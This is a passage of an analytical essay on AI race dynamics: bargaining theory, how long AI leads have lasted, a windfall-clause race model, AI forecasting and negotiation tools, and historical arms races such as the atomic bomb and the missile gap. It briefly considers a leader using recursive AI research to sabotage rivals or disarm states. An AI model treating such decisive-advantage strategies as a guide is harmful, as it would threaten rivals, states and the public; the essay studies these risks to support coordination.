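Powell has a stronger reply in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Even if A and B can't divide the prize and have nothing else to offer each other, they can draw lots for it with the same odds as a war. A expects 0.6 and B expects 0.4, each 0.1 more than they would expect from fighting. Even a side that hates gambling would rather draw lots, because a war is the same gamble with costs added.

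If B loses the draw, it gets nothing, but it could still expect 0.3 from a fight, so it fights. A would do the same if it lost. Both sides know this beforehand, so the lottery doesn't settle the dispute. They fight because neither can credibly promise to accept losing, which makes this a commitment problem.

Without enforcement, a lottery fails when the two sides need one. The loser will accept the result only if it expects to gain nothing by fighting, and a side that expected that would have given up the prize without a lottery. Mafia families probably found it easier to accept the result, because a family that fought over one contract could lose its chance at the next. A race to superintelligence may happen only once, in which case the loser would have no later chance to protect.

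Powell's argument reduces Fearon's three explanations to two, private information and commitment problems. Fearon had come close to this view, writing that there are "really only two ways" to explain war between rational states. Indivisible stakes and shifts in power therefore need the same remedy, a way to hold a party to a deal that it would later rather break. Information doesn't provide this, since A and B fight over the indivisible prize even though both know all the odds and costs.

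### Whether the first to superintelligence takes everything

The winner might take everything if AI could do AI research better than people. A company with such an AI could use it to build a better system, then use that one to build the next, until no rival could catch up. The company could use its lead to sabotage rivals, and a state could use such a lead to disarm other states. If this is right, a lottery for first place would be even harder to enforce than the one between A and B, because the loser would have to stand by while the winner became too strong to challenge, then trust the winner not to take more than the prize.

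Much of what people want from advanced AI is easy to share. Companies and governments can divide profits in any proportion. Many people can use the same system at once, and computing power is the main limit on how many. States can share control through a joint project or vetoes. Two states can't both dominate the world, but they can agree that neither will, which is a middle outcome between winning and losing.

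A leader in AI could share access by releasing its model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it. But users can then remove the model's safeguards, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that releasing dangerous models this way creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Letting others use the model over the internet is safer, but they then depend on the leader's promise not to cut them off. So the benefits of AI can be divided, but a loser may have no way to make sure it keeps getting its share.

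### How long leads have lasted

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Since then, 17 models have held first place. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the longest lasted 98 days.

These figures understate how long companies led, because they also count a lead as over when a company's own newer model overtakes its old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 for the next 98, so the company led for 194 days in a row. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 times that the record passed from one company to another, which would mean that a company's lead lasted roughly three to four months on average.

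Some of the changes may also not be real, because Epoch counts any increase in the top score, however small. In its June 2026 data, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points, but both scores were uncertain by several points.

The lag between models with downloadable weights and closed models shows how quickly others can get similar capabilities. From January to May 2026, the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI, or six months by a stricter test. The average for 2023 to October 2025 was three months, so the gap has not been closing. Epoch thinks the real gap may be larger than measured, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always release their best systems. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months. AISI found a gap of four to seven months,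 according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

The economist Brad DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, concludes that if the best model's lead over other models has really shrunk from 26% to 6%, AI is no longer a winner-take-all business. This is a reasonable conclusion about the market for today's models, since GPT-4 was ahead for almost a year and its rivals still caught up.

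### Why a short lead could still become decisive

A lead of the same length can matter much more when progress speeds up. Suppose a rival is always three months behind. If the leader's capability doubles every year, the leader is about 19% more capable than its rival. If AI takes over most of the research and capability starts to double every month, the leader is eight times as capable as its rival.

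Whether a three-month lead would be decisive depends on what the leader could do in that time. The leader might steal or sabotage a rival's work within days, but would need much longer to build factories and weapons. We can't learn from past leads which of these would matter, because GPT-4 could do little AI research by itself.

Leads may also get longer. Rivals keep up partly by studying the best released models or training their own on those models' answers. If a company stopped releasing its best systems, rivals would find it harder to keep up, and Epoch's index would no longer show how far ahead the company was.

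Still, the lead changes so often that no company can be sure of winning, so this is a good time for a deal to share the prize. Any company might lose and need its share.

### A pledge to share extreme profits

The windfall clause, a pledge to give away part of any enormous profits from AI, is one such deal. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to share the benefits of AI more fairly. Any one company is unlikely to make such profits, so the pledge's expected cost is low when the company signs it.

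The pledge can also make companies more careful. Bova and colleagues showed this with the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose enmity, *e*, is 0.5, so a working AI is worth 1 to the company that builds it and 0.5 to its rival. The leader is ahead by 0.2, and both companies know it.

Without a pledge, the leader takes precautions of 0.4. The rival could overtake it by cutting its own precautions to just under 0.2, but its AI would then have only a 20% chance of working, so overtaking is worth just under 0.2. Staying behind gives it a 40% chance of getting 0.5, which is worth 0.2. If the leader took precautions of 0.5, the rival could expect about 0.3 from overtaking and 0.25 from staying behind, so it would overtake. The leader therefore can't be more careful without losing its lead.

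A pledge makes losing less bad, which has the same effect as lower enmity. If *D* is the lead, *τ* is the share of the prize that companies pledge, and *v* is the value to them of a donated dollar compared with one they keep, the leader's precautions are

*D* × (1 − *τ* + *τv*) / (*e* × (1 − *τ*)),

up to a maximum of 1. If both companies value a donated dollar at 80 cents, this gives:

| Share pledged | Leader's precautions | Risk of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Rival's expected payoff |
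|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.51 | 49% | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 28% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 66% | 1.00 | 0% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The leader gives away part of the prize but is much more likely to have a prize at all. It does best with the smallest pledge that lets it take full precautions, which is about 65%. A larger pledge gives up more money without adding any safety.

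The companies don't have to be very generous for this to work. The leader in this example would gain from a suitable pledge if it valued a donated dollar at more than about 29 cents. But a leader that is ahead by 0.5 or more can already take full precautions and win, so a pledge would only cost it money.

It therefore helps to sign the pledge before anyone knows who will lead. If two companies each expect their capabilities to fall between 0 and 2, both gain from pledging to donate the whole prize as long as they value a donated dollar at about 58 cents or more. With five companies, about 33 cents is enough, because a race without a pledge is more dangerous with five companies than with two, and each company is less likely to win it.

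Bova and colleagues assume that the companies can divide the prize, so their model doesn't cover prizes that money can't replace. The clause shares only the profits, which were already easy to divide, and a share of them wouldn't compensate a founder who wanted to be first or a state that feared its rival would use AI to disarm it.

### Whether the winner would pay

The pledge binds no company until all have signed, and a company that later finds itself ahead usually still wants to keep it. If both companies in the example had pledged everything, the leader would expect 0.80 with the pledge and 0.40 without it. The leader would want to negotiate the pledged share down to 65%, but not to cancel the deal.

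But once the company has won, the danger is over and the company gains by keeping the money. A court could make it pay, unless it has become too powerful for the court to force. In that case, the winner's promise to pay is as weak as the loser's promise to accept the result of a lottery.

In the model, doubt about whether the winner would pay has the same effect as a smaller pledge. If both companies pledge everything but think there is only a 50% chance that a winner would have to pay, they behave as if they had pledged half for certain, and the risk of disaster is 28% instead of zero. A company could reduce the doubt by handing something over in advance, such as shares that pay a charity only if profits pass a very high level. The charity would then already own its part, but the shares would still be worth nothing if the winner could ignore the law.

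### What a forecast could settle

Nobody knows yet how decisive a lead would be, but it is a question of fact. Forecasters could estimate how much AI will speed up its own development, how long the second company would take to catch up, and whether the first could do anything irreversible in the meantime. Epoch's records would be more useful for this if companies also reported how good their unreleased models were.

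Whether companies can rely on a pledge depends partly on how likely they think a decisive lead is. Suppose they have pledged everything, and a winner will pay unless its lead is so decisive that no court could make it pay. In the example, they will take full precautions if they put the chance of such a lead at no more than about 35%. If they put it at 60%, the risk of disaster is 39%. A forecast that persuaded them to lower their estimate from 60% to 30% would therefore make the pledge work.

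If the forecast instead confirmed that a decisive lead was likely, the companies would know they couldn't count on the winner to pay. They would then have to find an enforcer that the winner couldn't overpower, or prevent anyone from getting that far ahead.

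## What forecasting, sensemaking and negotiation tools supply

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that AI systems might provide some of the information that rivals lack. They think automated negotiation, for example, could help companies and countries find alternatives to racing and commit to them. They suggest that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on speeding up helpful applications of AI.

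Forethought, a research group, has since published sketches of how such tools could work. Some would make forecasts or negotiate. Others, called sensemaking tools, would gather, check and explain evidence to help people understand a situation. Companies already sell AI forecasts, but most of the other tools exist only in basic versions or have not been built.

### What goes in and what comes out

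Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a forecasting tool that takes a question in ordinary words, makes it precise, checks how often similar things have happened, searches for recent evidence, and returns a probability with an explanation. Alexander tried a forecasting tool for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asking whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The tool took five minutes, cost $8, and returned a probability of 7% with a list of 212 sources. A competing system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

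A forecast can help rivals coordinate only if both trust it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope that systems with strong track records on many subjects could bring the rivals' expectations closer together.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a fact-checking tool that would extend the community notes on the social network X to the rest of the internet. On X, a correction appears beside a post if a large share of readers from across the political spectrum find it helpful. AI could write these notes and predict which ones readers would accept, for perhaps one to ten cents per short post.

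A reliability tracker would collect a public figure's past statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, compare each with what happened, and rate the person separately for each category. Forethought hopes this would reward people for being right about technology rather than for being persuasive. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also expect better fact-checking to prevent coordination failures that come from trusting the wrong people. But readers would have to accept low ratings for people they like, and people with low ratings would have good reason to attack the tracker or set up their own.

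Other tools would help organisations understand their position. A scenario planner takes a description of a situation and a proposed action. AI systems play the people and organisations involved, and another AI decides what their choices lead to. After hundreds of runs, the user sees which outcomes were common and where a small change made a large difference. An open-source intelligence tool analyses mostly public information. It starts with a news story and offers possible explanations for what someone did, with evidence for each. Forethought thinks that if many people had analyses like these, it would be harder for anyone to exploit what others don't know.

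Leaders who use a scenario planner have to trust it before they can check it, since nobody will know until 2030 whether a scenario about 2030 was any good. The choice of AI model could also matter a lot, as it did when Pham and colleagues had language models play a race game.

In automated negotiation, each party tells an AI delegate what it wants. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes delegates that communicate through a neutral AI mediator, which receives private information from each side and searches for deals that all parties would like. Each party must trust its delegate to serve its interests and the mediator to be fair and keep secrets. The main attraction is that AI can compare many more deals than people, who can compare only a few at a time. An agreement with 20 terms and two options for each has more than a million possible versions.

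Forethought also proposes AI arbitrators, which would settle disputes cheaply and could release or withhold money the parties had deposited beforehand. It admits that high-stakes cases would require a level of security and proven neutrality that is not yet possible.

If the tools worked as intended, they would reach these causes:

| Tool | What it supplies | Cause it reaches | What that cause still needs |
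|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Estimates of facts nobody yet knows | Disagreement about the danger | Rivals who believe the forecast, and a danger high enough to make slowing worthwhile |
| Fact-checking | Public corrections of false claims | Disagreement that rests on false claims | Agreement on how to interpret the true ones |
| Reliability tracking | Records of accuracy and kept promises | Doubt about what a rival will do | A rival that values its reputation more than a lead |
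| Scenario planning | Possible consequences of each choice | Disagreement about where racing leads | Evidence that real leaders behave like the simulated ones |
| Open-source intelligence | Clues to a rival's strength and intentions | Hidden capabilities and resolve | Access to what the rival keeps secret |
| Automated negotiation | Deals that each side may prefer to racing | Private information, and stakes that are hard to divide | A reason to be honest with the mediator, and enforcement |
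| AI arbitration | Quick rulings, with penalties if there are deposits | Conflicting incentives | Proof of a breach, and deposits that a winner can't take back |
| AI inspection | A verdict on whether a rival is complying | Hidden breaches | Genuine records and a prompt response |

### AI forecasters against people

Forecasting tools are the easiest of these to test. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put the best AI model at 0.101 and superforecasters at 0.081.

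Those scores come from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions, such as whether a share price will rise, come from databases, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On the market questions, a system from Cassi AI ranked above them for the first time. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, gives the August scores as 76.6 for Cassi and 75.6 for the superforecasters, on a scale where always answering 50% would score about 50 and perfect forecasts would score 100.

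The human forecasts date from July 2024, so the two groups answered different questions and the institute had to adjust for the questions' difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although discussion and updating are a large part of their method. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result. But the institute itself warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn.

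Another problem is that the forecasters could see the market price. Dominus calculates that someone who copied it would score 70.9, and that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price. The institute's basic models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters seem to have improved on the price. But because forecasters could start from it, the results are a poor guide to questions about AI risk that have no reliable market price.

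Live contests are a fairer test because people and AI answer the same new questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of analyses by the forecasting website Metaculus, reports that a team of professionals beat a team of bots in all four quarterly contests between mid-2024 and mid-2025. The margins were about 9 to 20 points, though the smallest could have been luck. In May 2026, the best general-purpose model still trailed the professionals by about 16 points. Systems built for forecasting do better than general-purpose models, by an amount the review equates to nine months of progress in the underlying models.

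In spring 2026, people took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, and an AI came third. In the summer cup, which ended in September, AI systems came first, second and fifth, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. The best AI forecasters are probably about as good as the best individual people at short-term questions about public events, but it is too early to say they are better.

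### Forecasting AI itself

Forecasts of AI progress have a worse record. The top human and AI forecasters have underestimated this progress every year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. It cites, for example, the forecast they made this summer of only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a small set of famous mathematical problems, during 2026. Some experts reply that these underestimates may amount to a single mistake, because AI abilities tend to improve together, so a forecaster who is too cautious about one will be too cautious about the rest.

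Extending past trends has sometimes worked better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* used this method to project that AI would match superforecasters on database questions in June 2026 and on market questions in August. By the institute's measure, AI did so in May and at the end of June, respectively. In February, Metaculus (2026) made a similar projection that AI would pass its community of forecasters by April, but in May AI was close and had still not passed it. Errors of a month or two are small, but this method can't foresee a sudden change in the rate of progress, which is what worries many people about AI.

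Two companies considering a slowdown would want answers to harder questions, such as how much a six-month delay would reduce the chance of disaster. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions (what will happen if something else does) than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year ago. Even a good conditional forecast may not show cause and effect. Companies might slow down only after an alarming accident, for example, so disasters could be more common after slowdowns even if slowing down makes them less likely.

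The institute is now studying this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see the effect. Nobody can rerun history that way to see what a slowdown in AI would have changed. A forecaster also can't build a track record on extinction, so companies would have to judge its estimate of *q* by its record on other subjects.

### Whether leaders act on forecasts

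Little evidence shows that better forecasts change what leaders do. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, one seller says hedge funds are the quickest to buy AI forecasts because they can make money from them. Another company, Mantic, has worked for the British government, but that doesn't show that the government changed any decision as a result. In the World Economic Forum's *AI in strategic foresight*, 167 experts who help organisations plan for the future valued AI mainly for saving time, and many doubted the quality of its output.

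Alexander also asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and they answered 1% and 2.2%. People in his movement have put a lot of money and effort into such a treaty, and he admits that the forecasts worried him. He kept his hopes because he thought the question was unlike those that AI forecasters are good at, and he may be right, given their record on AI questions. It is still a bad sign for the tools that someone so impressed by them set aside the first forecast that seriously challenged his views.

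None of this shows that a better forecast has led a company or government to slow AI development. The form of the forecasts may be part of the reason. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that leaders can do little with a single probability unless they also know why something is likely and what would make it less so, and that AI can answer such questions much faster than a team of people.

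### Whether knowledge or incentives are the bottleneck

Even accurate AI forecasts may not slow a race. Alexander points out that governments already follow policies that no honest, well-informed expert supports, so one more expert's advice may not change much. The two-company game gives a stronger reason for doubt, since fully informed companies in it still race at *q* = 0.2.

Even a useful tool may not reach the people who need it. Forethought expects that someone inside each organisation will have to risk their reputation to get it adopted, and that diplomats will adopt negotiation tools later than businesses. Confidential monitoring may need money from governments or donors, because its benefits are too widely spread for any one customer to pay. So the tools could become common in finance and business long before they affect an agreement on AI.

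Forethought doesn't claim that awareness is enough, and concedes that the problems may be impossible to solve even if no one makes avoidable mistakes. But its proposals suggest several ways the tools could help despite bad incentives.

A shared forecast could make a deal possible between companies that disagree about the danger. Suppose A puts *q* at 0.2, B puts it at 0.5, and a forecasting tool's estimate is also 0.5. If A averages its own estimate with the tool's, it has to give the tool's more than 58% of the weight before the average passes 0.375, where slowing can become worthwhile. If the tool's estimate is 0.4, the weight has to be more than 87.5%. A therefore keeps racing if it gives the forecast only half the weight. Half the weight could still be enough to change what B does. If the tool's estimate were 0.2, B would start racing whatever A did once it gave that estimate more than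 about 42% of the weight.

Better analysis could also expose bluffs. In the earlier bargaining example, A couldn't tell whether B was tough or soft, demanded 0.85, and ended up in a contest half the time. Suppose an intelligence tool identifies B's type correctly 80% of the time. A will demand only 0.65 when the tool points to a tough B, and the overall chance of a contest falls to 10%. If the tool is right only 55% of the time, A will ignore it, because A must be more than about 57% sure that B is tough for the smaller demand to be worthwhile.

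But B can adapt to the tool. Forethought expects such analysis would give people more reason to be careful about what they reveal, so a soft B would try harder to look tough. A reliability tracker would help even less, because a successful bluff leaves no record. If A believes B is tough and makes the smaller demand, nobody finds out whether B would have fought.

Forecasts could also build public support for penalizing racing. A penalty would change the payoffs, so it could work even where informed companies prefer to race. At *q* = 0.2, the penalty would have to exceed 14, over a quarter of what a company gets if both slow. Voters who believed a frightening forecast might support liability or a tax of that size, but someone would still have to turn their concern into a penalty. Voters who fear a foreign rival more than an accident might instead punish a government for slowing down.

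Negotiation tools are most useful when a good deal exists that nobody has found. In the earlier example where a worried B could pay an optimistic A to slow down, A would accept anything above 14 and B would pay up to 37.5. A mediator that heard both figures could suggest a payment in between, while A and B might each hold out for too much if they negotiated directly. But A would still have a reason to tell the mediator that it needed 30. Forethought acknowledges that, because of known impossibility theorems, no mediator can remove every such reason to mislead without giving up many good deals.

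When both companies know that *q* is 0.2, an even split is an obvious deal, but they still need a reason to keep it. If each deposited more than 16 with an arbitrator and lost it by racing, slowing would become the best choice whatever the other did. Such deposits are the strongest answer to the claim that tools can't fix incentives. They work only if the arbitrator can prove a breach and the courts or the contract can enforce its ruling. A company or state that expected to become powerful enough to take its deposit back would have little reason to keep the deal.

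Forethought warns that AI companies might use the same tools to collude against the public, and that tools for making binding commitments could also make threats more credible. Rivals negotiating a slowdown may need to keep their methods secret, but if they also keep the terms secret, outsiders will have no way to tell the agreement from a cartel.

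## Three races in which missing information arrived

Nobody has yet shown that an AI forecast slowed a race, but rivals have sometimes learned without AI how wrong they were about each other. Twice in the twentieth century, American leaders who feared they were losing an arms race found out that they were well ahead. They could have slowed down then if that fear had been their only motive, but they didn't. In 2026, AI companies instead learned about the danger of their own systems while they were still racing.

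### The atomic bomb after Germany fell behind

American and British scientists began work on an atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. According to Houghton's dissertation on American scientific intelligence, the Americans believed the German project was significantly ahead of theirs. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence about the German project. He assumed that the Germans knew as much as his own scientists, an assumption that suited him because he wanted the American project to move faster.

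At about the same time, the Germans decided not to make a bomb a priority. They understood that one was possible, but thought it would take an immense effort, more than they could manage. They also decided this partly because they underestimated the Americans, who they thought were very unlikely to succeed either. So the Americans sped up to beat a rival that had just dropped out.

The Americans learned the truth slowly. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no progress toward a bomb. It could easily account for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, and saw no sign of the huge factories needed to build one. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely. But he wouldn't treat this as final while reports that Germany had enough raw material remained unexplained.

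In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was describing the race to them in the past tense. In November, investigators who followed the Allied armies into Strasbourg found German research papers. Their scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later called the papers "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in research on reactors, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. At the time he was less sure, and Groves seems to have been fully convinced only in the spring of 1945, when the Allies had captured the German scientists and their materials.

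The Americans therefore needed about two and a half years to find good evidence of a decision the Germans had made in 1942. It is hard to prove that a secret project doesn't exist. Suppose Groves at first thought a German bomb project was as likely as not, and that his spies would miss a real one 30% of the time. If they found nothing, the chance that Germany had a project would still be about 23%. If they would miss a real one only 5% of the time, the chance would be about 5%. But if Groves thought that facing a German bomb without an American one would be 50 times as bad as building a bomb unnecessarily, he should have continued building at any chance above 2%.

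This doesn't explain why the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested its first bomb in July, eight months after the discovery at Strasbourg, and dropped two on Japan in August. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos laboratory after it became clear that Germany had no bomb. He later said that "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be", though he may have had other reasons for leaving.

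By then the American government had another use for the bomb. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime research, had told President Roosevelt in June 1943 that the project's emphasis would shift if the government planned to use the bomb against Japan instead of Germany. Fear of a German bomb had started the project, but the government no longer needed that fear to continue it.

The information might have mattered more if it had come earlier. Suppose a bomb costs 10 to build, and is worth 15 to a government that fears a German bomb but 5 to one that would use it only against Japan. A government that knew in 1942 that there would be no German bomb wouldn't start, but one that learned this in late 1944, after spending 8, would finish, because it would have to pay only 2 more for something worth 5. These numbers are invented, but the Americans did decide to move from research to production in the months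 of 1942 when they feared Germany most.

Earlier news might not have stopped the Americans. They didn't slow down when the British gave them a reassuring assessment in late 1943, and the remaining doubt suited Groves because it justified almost anything he wanted to do. A government fighting a world war might also have wanted such a weapon whatever its enemies were building.

The bomb project also differs from the coordination failures discussed so far, because Germany and the United States were at war and could hardly have agreed to slow down together. It is evidence only about whether a country racing out of fear will stop on its own when it learns that its rival isn't racing. The United States didn't stop, most likely because by 1945 it expected to gain from the bomb whatever Germany did.

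### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within weeks it launched the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union was giving its missile programme extremely high priority, but they knew little about the programme. A history by the CIA (1975) finds that the dispute that followed grew out of "an information gap of major proportions".

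The fear was that by about 1961 the Soviet Union would have hundreds of ICBMs and the United States only a few dozen. The Soviets might then be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate in strength. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, Kennedy warned that the most critical years of the gap would probably be 1960 to 1964.

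The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. In the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Tim Naftali explains that Khrushchev decided in late 1959 to cut his conventional forces and rely on missiles that would take years to develop. He knew he was behind and feared that the Americans would take advantage, so he bluffed. He could check whether the bluff was working because an American army colonel who spied for him had access to the secret American estimates.

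Khrushchev was like the soft B in the earlier bargaining example, who gets better terms by convincing A that he is tough. But A can only make a demand or fight in that example. The United States could also build more missiles, so a successful bluff could leave the Soviet Union further behind.

American estimates of the number of Soviet ICBM launchers fell as better information came in from satellite photographs, spies and intercepted communications. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, a top-secret assessment from September 1961 that the State Department has since published in part, put the number at 10 to 25. In June the agencies had estimated 50 to 100. Another memo in the Office's collection shows that by September estimates within the government ranged from "a few" to 125.

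| Year the estimate is for | When analysts made it | Operational Soviet ICBM launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Early 1960 | 140 to 200 |
| 1961 | June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| 1961 | September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| 1961 | September 1961, Air Force dissent | About 50 |
| 1963 | September 1961 | 75 to 125 |
| 1963 | September 1961, Air Force dissent | About 250 |
| 1963 | October 1963 | 105 to 120 |

Even the estimate of 10 to 25 launchers was probably too high. The journalist Fred Kaplan, speaking at the JFK Library, put the real number in 1961 at four. The analysts had good coverage of only a little more than half the areas where they thought ICBMs were most likely to be, so they allowed for some launchers they hadn't found.

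Some analysts were also slow to believe what they saw. In the mid-1950s they had expected the Soviet Union to build about 500 bombers by 1961. When it became clear that the Soviets weren't building that many, analysts concluded that they must be building missiles instead, and Kaplan points out that they still expected 500. Almost everyone in American intelligence thought the Soviets wanted to be able to disarm the United States in a surprise attack. A few dozen missiles couldn't do that, so accepting the low numbers meant giving up this view of Soviet aims.

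The Air Force, which would operate any new American missiles and bombers, stood to gain a bigger budget from a high estimate. But Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, said in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that Air Force officers had misinterpreted the data without meaning to mislead anybody.

### What the Americans did with the good news

Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, told WGBH that the Pentagon's civilian leaders had concluded by February or March 1961, months before the September estimate, that the missile gap was in America's favour. McNamara said so at an informal meeting with reporters, which embarrassed the White House because Kennedy had campaigned months earlier on the claim that the Soviets were ahead.

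In October Gilpatric gave a public speech about American military strength. Kennedy and the State Department had approved it, according to Time's *Our Real Strength*. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*, he explained that the speech was partly a message to the Soviet Union about access to Berlin. The balance of power was now close to common knowledge, but the Americans used it to strengthen their position in that dispute rather than to propose that both sides stop building weapons.

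They also kept building. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, which reached the White House in late September 1961, recommended expanding the force from 122 ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles in mid-1961 to 1,887 in mid-1967. The 1967 total included 900 Minuteman missiles in protected underground silos, 100 mobile Minuteman missiles and 656 Polaris missiles on submarines. The Air Force and Navy wanted 3,569 missiles in total.

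By 1967 the United States had most of what McNamara had asked for. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), he counted 1,000 Minuteman launchers and another 656 missile launchers on Polaris submarines.

One explanation for the build-up is that satellites could show how many missiles the Soviets had, but not how many they would have later. At the JFK Library, the historian John Prados compares this to the difference between counting a city's trains today and predicting how many it will decide to buy in ten years. McNamara wrote that the number of ICBMs the Soviets would have in the mid-1960s was "intrinsically uncertain", because it depended on decisions that they might not have made yet and that American decisions would influence. The September estimate suggested that from about 1963 the Soviets could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year.

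This matters because missiles take a long time to build. McNamara put the lead time for a Minuteman in a protected silo at about 26 months, so one ordered in September 1961 would be ready in late 1963. If the Soviets started adding 125 launchers a year and the United States waited to see this before ordering more, the Soviets could add about 270 before the first new American missile was ready. The United States therefore had to plan for the Soviet force of 1963 or later, and knowing that the 1961 force was small helped only partly.

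But the same memorandum gives reasons to think the United States could have waited. McNamara was confident that the Americans would notice a larger Soviet build-up in time to respond. He was also expanding production capacity to more than 60 Minutemen a month, several times the rate at which the Soviets could deploy missiles. And he expected the United States to have about 850 ICBMs in mid-1964, when the Soviets would most likely have 200 to 400. Those 850 would match even the Air Force's most pessimistic forecast of Soviet strength.

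So uncertainty about the future can explain some of the build-up but probably not all of it. Besides being able to retaliate against Soviet cities, McNamara wanted to be able to strike the bombers and missiles the Soviets had left after an attack, to limit further damage. His list of targets for 1967 included 400 to 1,100 protected Soviet ICBM sites, although he had no evidence that the Soviets were protecting any. He hoped the United States would still have substantial military superiority after a Soviet attack. If both sides want superiority, no amount of information can satisfy them both.

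He did reject the goal of being able to disarm the Soviet Union by striking first. He thought this was almost certainly infeasible, and that the Soviets would probably find the threat intolerable and might start an arms race. The Soviets may not have seen the difference between a force built to strike their missiles after a Soviet attack and one built to strike first.

Domestic politics pushed in the same direction. In November 1961 General Maxwell Taylor told Kennedy that the military services thought McNamara's programme was too small, while a number of Kennedy's staff thought it was too big (*Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*). McNamara's proposal was a compromise between them. Earlier decisions also accounted for almost four-fifths of the money he requested for these forces in 1963, so much of the build-up was under way before anyone saw the new estimate.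 Kennedy still presented it as an achievement in November 1963, telling an audience in Fort Worth that he had raised the planned number of Polaris submarines from 24 to 41 and Minuteman purchases by more than 75%.

Another reading is that the information restrained the Americans, because without it they would have built even more. McNamara turned down nearly half of what the services wanted, saving about $10 billion over five years. Refusing them would have been harder if everyone had believed that the Soviets had hundreds of ICBMs. But he justified the refusal by saying that the extra missiles would destroy few additional targets. In the middle case of his calculations for 1965, either his force or the larger one the services wanted would destroy about 80% of the industrial floor space in the largest Soviet cities.

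Arguments about the size of the force continued for years. In December 1963 the budget director, Kermit Gordon, questioned the need for more than 950 Minutemen (*Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*). When McNamara later cut the approved number from 1,200 to 1,000, Earle Wheeler, the country's most senior military officer, objected because he was worried about losing some of America's superiority (*Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*). His objection shows how far the debate had moved from the fear of being behind.

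The Soviets built much more slowly in these years. According to the estimate for 1963 published by the Office of the Historian, they had begun all 18 of their known ICBM complexes before December 1961, and then their programme was interrupted, apparently for technical reasons. In 1962 Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba. Many historians think he did this partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs. If so, the public exposure of his bluff may have made the world more dangerous for a time.

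By 1967 McNamara believed that the Soviet Union wasn't seriously trying to gain the ability to disarm the United States. He called the question "in a sense -- irrelevant", because the United States would keep its ability to retaliate whatever the Soviets intended. By his own figures, 400 weapons delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy more than a third of its population and half of its industry, and the American forces on alert carried more than 2,200. He planned for the worst plausible case, so a large margin made sense if an attack might destroy many of those weapons. But someone who plans for that case will be slow to reduce his forces after learning that the most likely case is much better.

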